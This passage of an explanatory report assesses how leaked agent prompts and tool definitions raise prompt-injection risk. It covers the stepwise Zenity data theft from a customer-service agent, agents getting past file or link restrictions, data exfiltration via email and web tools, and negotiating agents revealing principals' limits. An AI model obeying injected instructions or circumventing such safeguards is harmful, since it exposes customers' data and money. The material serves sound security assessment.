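On average, the full instructions raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, more than ten times the gain from names in either of the other studies. That would mean about 500 more successes in a thousand attempts, compared with 50 in the shop example, which assumed a five-point rise.

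Individual agents differed widely from the average. Cline was the easiest to mislead without its instructions, and knowing them raised the attack's success rate by only 10 points. Cursor resisted almost every attack made without its instructions, but knowing them raised the success rate by 87 points. If each successful attack does equal damage, the formula makes Cursor's leak nearly nine times as harmful as Cline's, although Cline was by far the more dangerous agent before any leak.

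The similar public prompts worked as well as the full instructions. They did better against three agents and worse against two, which suggests that the differences are mostly chance. For an assessor, this means that a second leak of a product's instructions may matter very little, even if the first mattered a great deal. Rewriting a prompt after a leak may not restore much protection either, because an attacker with the old version still knows most of what is useful.

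The 50 points may be a high estimate, because Xie, Liu and colleagues designed their search around the hidden instructions, and removing them took away its main source of ideas. An attacker who started without the instructions would probably build a different attack and do better than 20%. A hand-written attack from earlier work averaged 50% on the same simulated agents, but its design also drew on details from leaked prompts, so it doesn't show what an uninformed attacker can achieve.

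The agents were also simulations, and the researchers judged only each agent's first response. When they tried their best descriptions on the real products, the attack succeeded in 50% of cases on average, against 2% for the hand-written one. So the attack can work outside a simulation, but the researchers ran no test on the real products without the hidden instructions, so the result doesn't show how much the leak contributed to that success.

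Knowing the instructions was not enough when the model changed. The researchers tested the descriptions they had tuned on Claude Sonnet 4 on simulated agents running GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average success rate fell from 87% to 26%, and the rate for Copilot fell from 85% to almost zero. All four models date from 2025. In the red-teaming study, a related attack always failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, so a leak may help attackers much less when the agent's model resists injection well. Nobody has yet run the comparison on the newest models.

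Inside knowledge produced a smaller gain in another attack. In *ToolTweak* (2025), an attacker rewrites a tool's name or description so that agents choose it over its competitors. Agents chose the target tool about 20% of the time before the attack, around 60% when the attacker knew neither the users' requests nor the competing tools, and around 80% when the attacker knew both. A leak of tool definitions would reveal the competing tools but not the requests, so it would add at most about 20 percentage points, half the gain from the attack without inside knowledge. Choosing a tool also does no damage by itself.

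Most other injection studies test only one level of attacker knowledge. The attacker in *TopicAttack* (2025) knows nothing about the system prompt or the model, the one in *Agent Hacks Agents* sees the tools but not the private instructions, and the one in the red-teaming study has both. An assessor can't measure the harm a leak adds by subtracting one study's success rate from another's, because the agents, models and attackers' goals also differ.

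In experiments that vary the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's gain ranges from about two points for a pair of names to about fifty for the full instructions of a coding agent. None of these experiments tested a refund limit, a fraud threshold or an approval rule, so an assessor has to base an estimate of the gain on the rule's content and on what the agent would have revealed or done without the leak.

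## How the agent's tools change the severity

The harm a leak adds depends on how much more often it lets attackers succeed and how much damage each success does. An agent's tools largely determine the damage. To show this, we change only the tools and keep the shop's four leaked sentences and the assistant's customer service purpose the same. We assume that only the prompt's wording enforces the $200 refund limit and the privacy of other customers' orders, and that the attacker has both the prompt and the tool definitions.

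### From no tools to other people's accounts

An assistant with no tools can only write text. A customer who knows the refund limit may get the assistant to promise a $200 refund, but the assistant can't issue it, and an employee can withdraw the promise. The privacy rule protects nothing because the assistant has no orders to reveal. Customers can still embarrass the company. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers found that it would swear on request. The Economist called the episode annoying rather than costly, in an article quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

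A tool that reads public web pages gives no access to orders or money, so the two leaked rules are still useless to an attacker. However, people who never talk to the assistant can now influence it. A competitor could post a product review that contains an instruction to tell customers that a lamp is a fire hazard. The shop can remove the review, but it may never find out who received the false warning.

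Some tools that appear only to read data can also send it. An attacker can get an agent to put private text in a web address, and the site's owner sees that text when the agent opens the address. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) sorted the 69 tools in AgentDojo's simulated applications by what they could do. Of these, 44 only looked up the user's own data and 24 changed or sent something. Shavit put the last tool, which fetched web pages, in a separate class because the address could carry data out. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram described a similar attack on the note-taking product Notion, whose agent could pass a client list to an outsider through its web search tool.

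Once the assistant can look up orders, the privacy rule is the only thing that stops a customer from reading a neighbour's order. An attacker learns from the leaked rule that the assistant can probably see other people's orders, and from the tool definition that a lookup needs only an order number. The assistant's reply contains the data, so the attacker doesn't need an email tool. The shop can't undo a disclosure, and it can't replace a leaked home address the way it can a card number. In a test by the security company Tenable, a travel-booking agent gave the researchers full payment card details despite strict instructions to verify customers' identities, according to Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data*.

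If the assistant has an email tool, an attacker can steal data without being in the conversation. The attacker might put an instruction in the delivery notes of their own order, and an employee who later asks the assistant about that order would trigger the theft. The leaked tool definition shows the attacker whether the assistant can choose the recipient. If the tool sends only to the address on the customer's account, the attacker learns that this attack won't work.

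The refund limit becomes valuable to an attacker, who can use it to decide how much to claim, when the assistant can change records or move money. The definition of the refund tool also shows which values the model fills in. In a test, Tenable (2025) changed the price field of a booking and got a free tour. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the problem partly to overly broad update permissions, since the agent needed to change bookings but not their prices. A company that keeps a history of its records can restore a price once it notices the change, and it may recover a refund if it acts before the customer spends the money. This damage is often less permanent than a disclosure, although the agent needs more power to cause it.

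An assistant that can run code can do things its developer gave it no tool for. Willison describes a November 2025 attack on Google's coding product Antigravity in which the file-reading tools blocked access to a protected file of passwords, so the model opened it with a system command. A leaked list of tools therefore understates what such an agent can do, and a rule that restricts one tool may not restrict the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates harm from 0 to 10, taking into account whether the damage is easy to repair or permanent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because the user can fully reverse it, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

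The most powerful version of the assistant acts under other people's identities, for example by logging in to the shop's systems with a manager's account. This can defeat even rules enforced outside the model. In Deployment C, the payment system would accept the manager's account as approval for a large refund. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized. If the leaked definitions name the account, an attacker learns that this agent is worth attacking. The shop would also struggle to undo the damage, because its logs would record the attacker's actions and the manager's own under the manager's name.

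### Why combinations matter more than single tools

An order lookup tool is fairly safe in an assistant that only employees use and that reads nothing written by outsiders, and an email tool is fairly safe in an assistant with no access to private data. But if an agent has both tools and reads messages from strangers, an attacker can use it to steal the shop's customer list.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A prompt injection in the untrusted content can make the agent send the private data to the attacker. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft. Willison argues that companies usually fix such flaws by blocking external communication, but that they can't protect users who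 combine tools from different suppliers themselves.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose user asks for recent posts about a conference. One post contains an attacker's instruction, and the agent follows it by reading a local file of keys and emailing it to the attacker. The social media, file and email tools all work as intended. Zhao, Hou and colleagues examined 12,230 tools that anyone can install, on 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. They found 1,062 tools, spread over 27.2% of the servers, that an attacker could use for one or more stages of such a theft.

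An attacker may not need to know in advance which tools the victim has installed, which limits how much leaked tool definitions help. File and email tools are so common that an attacker can guess at them, but an outsider would have to discover the name and parameters of a company's own customer lookup tool.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea beyond data theft to cover harmful actions. It lists three properties: (A) the agent processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can communicate externally or change state, which means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three, it must be supervised, either through human approval of its actions or through another reliable check.

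The table applies both tests to the shop's assistant. It is open to the public, so it always processes untrusted input.

| Tools | Does it meet the lethal trifecta? | Does it break the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Reads public web pages | No, it has no private data | No |
| Looks up any order | Yes, if a reply to a customer counts as external communication | Yes, on the same condition |
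| Looks up any order and sends email | Yes | Yes |
| Issues refunds only | No, there is no data to steal | Only if the payment system counts as sensitive |
| Runs code on the shop's servers, with internet access | Yes | Yes |
| Acts through a manager's account with access to orders, refunds and email | Yes | Yes |

An assessor could easily misapply the tests to the order-lookup assistant. Both frameworks mainly describe an agent that works for a trusted user while an outsider plants instructions in what it reads. When the user is the attacker, the agent can leak data through its ordinary chat replies, which an assessor who counts only tools will miss.

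The refund assistant can lose money repeatedly without meeting the trifecta, and it also satisfies the Rule of Two if the assessor doesn't treat the payment system as sensitive. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it covered more than data theft. He then added the objection that its diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe, although that pair can do harm without any private data. Meta's text presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary precautions, such as giving software only the permissions it needs.

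Neither test measures severity, so the assistant that can email one shop's orders gets the same result as the one with a manager's account. The tests also don't cover leaks, so a leak from an agent that fails both may still add little harm.

### Direct harm and data theft

Tools also affect how often attacks succeed, because models resist some requests more than others. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this, combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In each, a tool returned text containing the attacker's instruction, such as an online review of a doctor that tells the agent to book an appointment. Thirty of the instructions called for direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door, and needed one tool call. The other 32 called for data theft and needed two, one to collect the data and one to email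 it.

Two-step data thefts succeeded more often than direct attacks against 14 of the 20 agents for which Zhan and colleagues give detailed results. OpenAI's GPT-4, with a prompt that told it not to use tools harmfully, carried out 14.7% of the direct attacks and 31.9% of the thefts. It collected the data in 32.7% of theft cases and then sent it in 97.7% of those. The model apparently treated a bank transfer as dangerous more readily than a request to look something up. These models and percentages are long out of date, but the experiment shows why an assessor shouldn't count on a model to stop at the second step.

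*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. It tested four models, each with 500 attacks in each of two agent designs. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agent decided each step as it went, and 79.05% of the time when it first wrote a plan. In most cases, the most successful attacks tampered with a workspace, for instance by mislabelling unfinished tasks. The models were more likely to treat attempts to destroy data or disrupt infrastructure as suspicious.

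A more powerful tool may therefore raise the damage per success while lowering the success rate. The increase in damage will usually matter more, since an attack that destroys a database is far worse than one that mislabels a task, even if it succeeds half as often. The pattern also suggests that a leaked rule could help an attacker who learns from it that $200 refunds are routine. The attacker could then make a theft look like routine work, which is when models seem to resist least. None of these experiments directly tested whether leaked rules help in this way.

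### Autonomy, memory and human approval

Two assistants with the same tools can differ in how much they do before a person sees the result. If the shop's assistant only drafts refunds for an employee to send, a run of claims for exactly $200 will be visible in the queue. If it pays the refunds itself at night, the shop may notice only at the end of the month. Autonomy makes damage harder to undo because more of it accumulates before anyone reacts, and it lets an attacker retry unseen after a failed attempt. Autonomy is one reason AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, raises a flaw's score according to the agent's capabilities.

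An agent's memory can supply private data that its tools don't. Claude's chat assistant remembers facts from earlier conversations and can open web pages. To prevent data theft, Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used links to get around this restriction. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got the assistant to spell out what it remembered by following them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), agents built on freely downloadable models commonly combine memory with unrestricted outward connections.

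Memory also weakens the Rule of Two, which counts properties within one session. An agent may store an instruction while reading a stranger's email and still have it in memory next week, when it is working on the company's accounts and reading nothing from outside. Each session would appear to satisfy the rule.

Meta recommends human approval for agents that need all three properties, but Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

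Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers may have cared less than real users would because they were not working on their own projects. The 97% figure does come from real use, however. More encouragingly, real users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. People seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to a small request that follows dozens of others.

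A shop should therefore ask employees to approve only the few refunds where their judgement matters. But the fewer refunds employees see, the more a leaked approval rule helps a fraudster who keeps every claim below the limit.

### A customer-service agent and a chatbot

In 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack in which it first learned an agent's tools and data sources, then misused them. Microsoft had published a video of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents without programming. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* attacked a simplified replica of that agent.

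The replica read every email that arrived in a customer-service inbox and forwarded each request to the right employee. It had a file listing who was responsible for each customer, a tool for reading customer records in Salesforce, and a tool for sending email. It worked without human involvement.

The researchers, acting as an outsider who knew only the inbox address, attacked it in four steps:

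1. They sent an email containing instructions that made the agent reply with the names of its data sources. The reply included the name of the file of responsible employees.
2. They sent a similar email asking about tools. The agent listed its email and customer-record tools, along with an internal search tool that came with Copilot Studio.
3. They sent an email that asked for the contents of the file by name, and the agent returned the whole file. It had only about ten rows, but Zenity estimates that the agent could have sent about 100 at a time.
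4. They used what they had learned about the customer-record tool to make the agent fetch records and email them out. It sent dozens of full records, as many as fitted into one message.

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft fixed it by 24 April, rated it critical for information disclosure, and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix was mainly a filter for known kinds of malicious instruction, and its researchers expect other wordings to get past it.

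The critical rating applies to the whole attack, not just the leaked names. Zenity didn't test whether an email that simply asked for all customer records would have worked without the first two steps. If it would have, the leak did little more than save the attacker some guesses. The agent's email tool made both halves of the attack possible. If the agent could have emailed only the company's own staff, the outsider would have received neither the list of tools nor the customer records.

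Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, showed that attackers can often easily learn which tools an agent has. They attacked the most popular custom versions of ChatGPT and extracted the instructions in more than 80% of cases. When they then attacked the developers' own tools and uploaded files, they obtained the contents every time.

A leak from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 did much less harm. Days after the chatbot launched, the student Kevin Liu got it to reveal its hidden instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney, and an order not to disclose that name. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine. They mostly concerned the chatbot's manner, the form of its answers, its use of web search and what it should decline to write.

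The leak of Bing's instructions embarrassed Microsoft and amused many people. Bing could search the web and write replies, but it had no access to anyone's mailbox, files or bank account, so a reader of the instructions had no such data to target. The comparison is imperfect because the leaked texts differ as well as the tools. Still, a list of Bing's tools would have been of little use to a thief, whereas the Copilot Studio replica's list named the tool that held the customer records.

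### Restricting tools

If an agent lacks the tool that an attack needs, the attack fails however persuasive its wording. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) therefore proposes hiding risky tools until a task requires them. The paper also checks whether the agent can still finish a task that legitimately needs a risky tool, since hiding every tool would keep the agent safe but make it useless.

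In a small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), attacks succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs when the agent saw its ordinary set of tools, and in none when a separate program showed it about 2.4 tools per task. The attacks usually failed because the agent couldn't call the tool the attacker wanted. But the program that chose the tools was also open to attack. When a malicious tool's description included an instruction to choose it for every task, a language model choosing the tools included it in all 39 tasks. An attacker who can add a tool to the catalogue may therefore get around the restriction.

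Shavit measured how much checking an agent's tool calls disrupts ordinary work, using logs of AgentDojo runs in which attackers had often taken control of an agent running on GPT-4o. A model read each user's request and listed the tools, recipients and other details that the task needed, and ordinary software then flagged any call that departed from the list. The full system would have cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, while rules about the order of steps caused most of the disruption.

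Shavit then dropped the ordering rules and stopped checking tools that only looked up the user's own data. With these changes, the system blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and let 4.3% of attacks through. The lookups could go unchecked because the harm came from a later step that wrote or sent something, which the system still checked. This is a reason to restrict tools that write or send before restricting tools that read, at least when the user is not the attacker. Shavit works for a security company, and the results assume that a blocked agent would not have found another route.

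AgentDojo's own defence, in which the model chooses its tools before it reads any outside data, seems to limit the agent even less. When Shavit scored it on the same tasks, it let 6.5% of attacks through and made the agent no less useful. But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDyn*. They wrote 60 harder tasks, which take about seven steps on average and require the agent to follow some helpful instructions it meets on the way, such as a request to log in before paying. Defences that depend on an initial plan, including choosing tools in advance, made the agent much less useful on these tasks. Restricting tools therefore has little effect on an agent's usefulness for predictable work, which is most of what a shop's assistant does, but makes a general assistant much less useful.

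Permission can also depend on the circumstances. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on helping to run a computer network. Some of the tickets and logs they read contained malicious instructions, including false claims that a manager had approved a change. The table shows the results of 240 attacks, and of legitimate cases where an approved change was the right action.

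| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | – |
| Safety wording in the prompt, best of three versions | 18.3% | – |
| Second model reviews the proposed action | 10.0% | – |
| Configuration tool blocked | 5.0% | 0% |
| Software checks the approval record | 0% | 100% |

Blocking the configuration tool prevented most of the damage, but it also prevented all of the useful changes. The remaining unsafe actions were probably disclosures of sensitive information, which require a different tool. The check against the approval record worked better because an attacker could write a false approval in a ticket but could not alter the record. The check would fail if someone tampered with the record. Even with the best prompt wording, almost one attack in five succeeded, so a shop that relies on the four sentences in its prompt is using the weakest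 kind of defence in the table.

Companies also let users choose restrictions. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits outbound connections that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't stop malicious instructions from reaching the model. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, described it as a tool for people at higher risk because it removes some useful functions. Willison approves of the design because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't fully protect against data theft.

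Better models may reduce the need for such sacrifices. Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 malicious scenarios, ten times each, on Claude Code with auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% with its own automatic reviewer. Shavit also found that attacks that had worked on the older agent never succeeded against a current one in a short live trial.

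The attacks on Claude were prepared against an older model and were not adapted to the models being tested. Adaptive attackers do much better. *New prompt injection papers* describes a 2025 study in which they broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Willison would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers agents that can't reach anything harmful.

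The shop could keep its refund tool but restrict it. Instead of accepting any order number and any amount, the tool would refund only the logged-in customer's own order, to the card that paid for it, up to $200 and once per order. Honest customers would barely be affected. A dishonest customer who had read the leaked prompt could still lie about a broken lamp, but could not use the assistant to empty the shop's account.

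## How the agent's purpose changes the severity

Two agents with identical tools can differ greatly in how much harm a leak adds, because people use them for different things. Some purposes need rules that work only while outsiders don't know them. Purpose also determines how much the agent's decisions are worth, and therefore how much someone gains by influencing one. It determines who deals with the agent, and whether those people want the same outcome as the company that runs it. It can also affect whether the law treats the instructions as a trade secret or requires someone to keep them confidential.

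### Three pairs of agents with the same tools

The agents in this table are invented. The two in each pair have the same tools, and the leaked lines are similar.

| Shared tools | Agent | Leaked line | What a reader can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a submission, attach a label | Recipe assistant | Label a dish "quick" if it takes under 30 minutes | Nothing of any use |
| Read a submission, attach a label | Insurer's fraud screener | Label a claim "pay" if it is under $500, otherwise "review" | Keep every false claim at $499 |
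| Read and send email | Writing aid | Keep letters under 300 words | Nothing of any use |
| Read and send email | Negotiating agent selling a van | Ask for $10,000 and accept no less than $8,000 | Offer $8,000 and refuse to go higher |
| Read an answer, return a mark | Study helper | Give one mark for each of these five points | Learn what a good answer covers |
| Read an answer, return a mark | Examiner | Give one mark for each of these five points | Memorise five points and pass without understanding the subject |

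The fraud screener's purpose makes it riskier than its tools alone would make it. It can only attach a label, but the insurer's payment software sends money whenever that label is "pay", so a wrong label can cost the insurer up to $499. A wrong label on a recipe would do little harm.

The writing aid and the negotiating agent differ in whether the people they deal with want the same outcome. A person who uses the writing aid wants a good letter, and so does the company that provides it. The van's buyer wants a low price, but the agent's purpose is to get a high one.

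The study helper and the examiner have the same tools and the same leaked line. A student who tricks the study helper into giving a high mark misleads only themselves, but one who tricks the examiner gets a certificate that employers will rely on. An employer's job-application screener is like the examiner, because applicants who know what it rewards can put that in their applications, and better candidates may lose places to them.

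*Whose Side Is Your Agent On* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes agents that take instructions from a user while talking separately to a counterparty whose interests may conflict with the user's. If such an agent's instructions leak to the counterparty, the user bears the loss, and the company that runs the agent may lose nothing.

### Permission rules and secret-dependent rules

A permission rule, such as "Refund at most $200", fails when someone gets past the limit. If the payment software rejects every larger refund, the shop can safely publish the rule. OWASP recommends enforcing controls such as authorisation this way, with ordinary software that behaves predictably and that people can audit.

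A rule that depends on secrecy loses its value when the people it applies to know it, even if nobody breaks it. For example, the van's reserve price is the lowest price the agent may accept. Even if a program blocked every sale below $8,000, a buyer who had read the prompt would pay $8,000 instead of perhaps $9,000. The fraud screener's $500 threshold has the same weakness, since a false claim for $499 complies with it.

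An assessor can tell the two apart by imagining that the company publishes the rule and its software enforces it perfectly. If the rule would still protect the company, it is a permission rule.

One instruction can both limit what an agent may do and reveal information to customers. For example, a shop might tell its assistant, "Refunds of up to $200 need no approval." Software can enforce that limit, but customers who see the instruction will still learn that no employee reads claims of $200 or less.

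How large the second effect is depends on what people do once they know the threshold. Suppose the insurer receives 100 false claims, 60 for $800 and 40 for $300 (these numbers are invented too). Reviewers catch 80% of the false claims they see, and the insurer pays every claim that nobody reviews. Before the leak, it loses 12 × $800 + 40 × $300, or $21,600. If the threshold leaks and all 100 claimants ask for $499, it loses $49,900. The leak adds $28,300 in losses, even though the software applied the rule correctly every time.

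Changing the rule would have reduced the loss, which better enforcement could not do. If employees also reviewed a random half of the claims under $500, the loss after the leak would fall to about $29,900. The insurer could then publish the threshold at much less risk, since a small claim would no longer be certain to escape review. However, reviewers would have more work, and honest customers would wait longer for their payments.

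OWASP advises developers to keep sensitive data in systems the model cannot directly access. The van's seller could store the reserve price in a separate program that answers only yes or no to each offer, so extracting the prompt would not reveal the price. However, if the program accepts the first offer that meets the reserve, a buyer who starts at $7,000 and raises the offer by $100 at a time will still get the van for $8,000.

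Even an agent that bargains properly can reveal its reserve price. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists four signals an observer can use: how quickly the agent responds, how its concessions change over the negotiation, how large they are, and how many rounds it takes to settle. A careful opponent may therefore estimate the reserve price without any leaked text, in which case a leak would add less to what the opponent knows.

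Some leaked secrets are easier to replace than others. An insurer can change its fraud threshold overnight, but a seller who cannot afford to sell a van for less than $8,000 is still bound by that limit after it leaks.

### Negotiating agents that reveal their limits

People have already given agents their private prices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings. Claude first asked each person what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to get and what they would pay, and Anthropic used the answers to write a system prompt for that person's agent. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone. One agent looking for a bicycle announced in its opening post that it had up to $100 to spend, and bought one for $65. Anthropic had given every participant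 the same $100, so the post revealed little, but in a market with real budgets it could have cost the buyer money.

In *Faithful Delegates*, Liu (2026) measured how often agents give such limits away by testing 17 openly available models on 1,435 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each agent's prompt contained the worst terms its principal would accept, along with some private facts. The agents stated the limit to the other side in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one of the models revealed the limit more often than they agreed to a deal beyond it. The best model overall seldom revealed the limit, but it once asked an internet company for a $165 credit while mentioning that its client would complain unless she got at least $145, and she got $145.

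To measure the effect of disclosure, Liu scripted the counterparty. It concedes by a fixed formula, but if it learns the agent's limit, it offers exactly that and goes no further. A careful rule-based agent that Liu wrote captured on average 70% of the available gain, which is the difference between the principal's limit and the best achievable deal. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the agent captured none of the gain, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 82% to 60%. When Liu forced the same disclosure on two language models, the share they captured fell by about 30 percentage points in the negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the disclosure.

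Liu wrote the counterparty to exploit any limit it learned, so the complete loss follows from the design. That loss is what a fully competent opponent could take, and Liu describes it as a worst case.

Liu also tried three remedies on one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. A software check on binding actions enforced the agent's permissions and blocked nearly all the deals the principal hadn't authorised. It didn't prevent the agent from disclosing secrets, because it didn't read the agent's messages. Adding a prompt from Li and Shi's work reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. A checklist of duties made no significant difference to how often the agent reached the right outcome without a breach.

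### What a leaked limit is worth to its reader

Game theory predicts that a negotiator who knows the other side's limit will take most of the gain, but language models often fail to do so. In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over groceries such as rice and soap. In some trials, each side knew only the range the other's limit came from. In others, one side knew the other's exact limit. The table shows how much of the available gain the seller captured.

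| Model | Neither side knows the other's limit | Seller knows the buyer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% |

All five models did worse as sellers when they knew more, and informed buyers did worse too. The uninformed side tended to open with an extreme demand, and the informed side gave way towards it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. The agents accurately worked out what the other side valued but did not reliably get better deals as a result, and the outcome depended largely on opening offers.

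A leaked limit can still do harm despite these results. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise profit, the agents got better deals but also became more dishonest, so a negotiator that a company trains itself may not have this weakness.

Newer models can also exploit exact values when the format gives them an advantage. In *Who Should Know What*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran a bargaining game in which the first player makes one offer and the other can only accept or refuse. When GPT-5.1 played both sides and knew only that a profitable deal existed, sellers who went first took 69% of the gain. They took 97% when both sides knew each other's exact values. Longer conversations narrowed the advantage for several models, but Grok 4.7 sellers who went first still took 99% in a six-message game.

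A leaked price limit can also leave both sides worse off by preventing deals. Erdogan and colleagues simulated auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. When agents knew the other traders' exact values, sellers on all ten models asked for more above their costs, and most models bid lower as buyers. Many bids no longer met the asking prices, and agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 realised 64% of the possible gains, compared with 95% when they knew only the order of the other traders' values.

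For the van, the assessor should assume that whoever reads the leaked instructions can use them. A person who knows the seller will accept $8,000 can offer that and wait, which takes no bargaining skill. The poor results of some language models matter only where the agent deals solely with other agents, and even there the results may improve.

### Applicants and authors who adapt to AI judges

Job applicants already try to influence AI screeners. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. About 1% contained text hidden from people but readable by software, such as white letters on a white page. In more than 90% of these résumés, the hidden text was only extra content, typically lists of skills, with no instructions to the model.

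Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants know employers use automated screening but haven't seen the prompts, so they have to guess which skills to list. If a prompt leaked, applicants who read it would know which skills to list and could name them in visible text. Detectors that look for hidden text, like the two that Zhang and colleagues built, would not catch them.

The advantage depends on how many applicants have it. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten résumés for an IT support job. When all ten applicants were equally qualified, adding one line of praise to a single résumé raised it by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 places with the older GPT-4o-mini. The benefit shrank as more applicants added the line, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it almost disappeared once about 80%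 had done so. When half the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five, a line ordering the model to rank the applicant first still let some less experienced applicants overtake more experienced ones.

These applicants added generic text and knew nothing about the screener's instructions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about leaks. It suggests that when a screener ranks applicants for a fixed number of places, a leak that one applicant keeps private harms fairness more than one that everybody reads. That reasoning doesn't apply to an examiner with a pass mark, because every student who memorises the five points can pass. A public leak also harms the employer, even when applicants' advantages cancel out, because if everyone lists the same skills, the list no longer helps to identify the people who have them.

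Academic authors do similar things. According to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), 18 preprints contained concealed instructions to AI reviewers in July 2025, ranging from requests for praise to detailed evaluation frameworks. Evidence on whether such instructions work is mixed. In a simple test in *Publish to Perish* (2025), the model gave a very favourable review with or without the hidden request, and it ignored a request not to mention weaknesses. Other controlled studies found that hidden instructions raised ratings, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026).

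The same survey reports that rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. This matters more than hidden text for judging leaks, because journals can search for hidden text and punish authors who use it, but they can hardly forbid a style that AI reviewers score highly. A leaked reviewing prompt could show authors what that style is.

Such a leak may also expose the reviewer's use of AI. The academic publisher Elsevier prohibits AI use in peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it. The same leaked prompt could therefore be evidence of misconduct at Elsevier and of ordinary practice at Springer Nature.

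### Fraud detection

Besides a threshold, a fraud system's hidden text can reveal what its detector misses. In *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026), a language model writes extra rules for a fraud detector that its operator doesn't want to retrain. The model needs information about what the detector misses, so its prompt divides the characteristics of transactions into two lists, according to how strongly each one pushes the detector towards recognising actual fraud. For those with the weaker influence, the prompt adds tables of how often fraud occurs at different values. It then asks for 50 rules, and ordinary software tests and selects among them.

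A criminal who obtained this prompt would learn the detector's weak points. Checks in the payment software couldn't undo this harm, because the prompt grants no permission that software could enforce. Customers don't talk to the model that writes the rules, so an outsider would probably have to break into the company's systems or bribe an employee to get the prompt. Once the new rules are running, they also limit the damage by covering some of the gaps that the prompt describes.

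Fraudsters can also learn how to avoid detection without a leak. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) notes that scammers constantly change their wording and tactics, so detectors that match fixed patterns soon go out of date. A claimant can submit false claims of different sizes and see which ones the insurer pays. A leak spares the claimant the time and the risk of getting caught while experimenting, and an assessor should count that advantage as the added harm.

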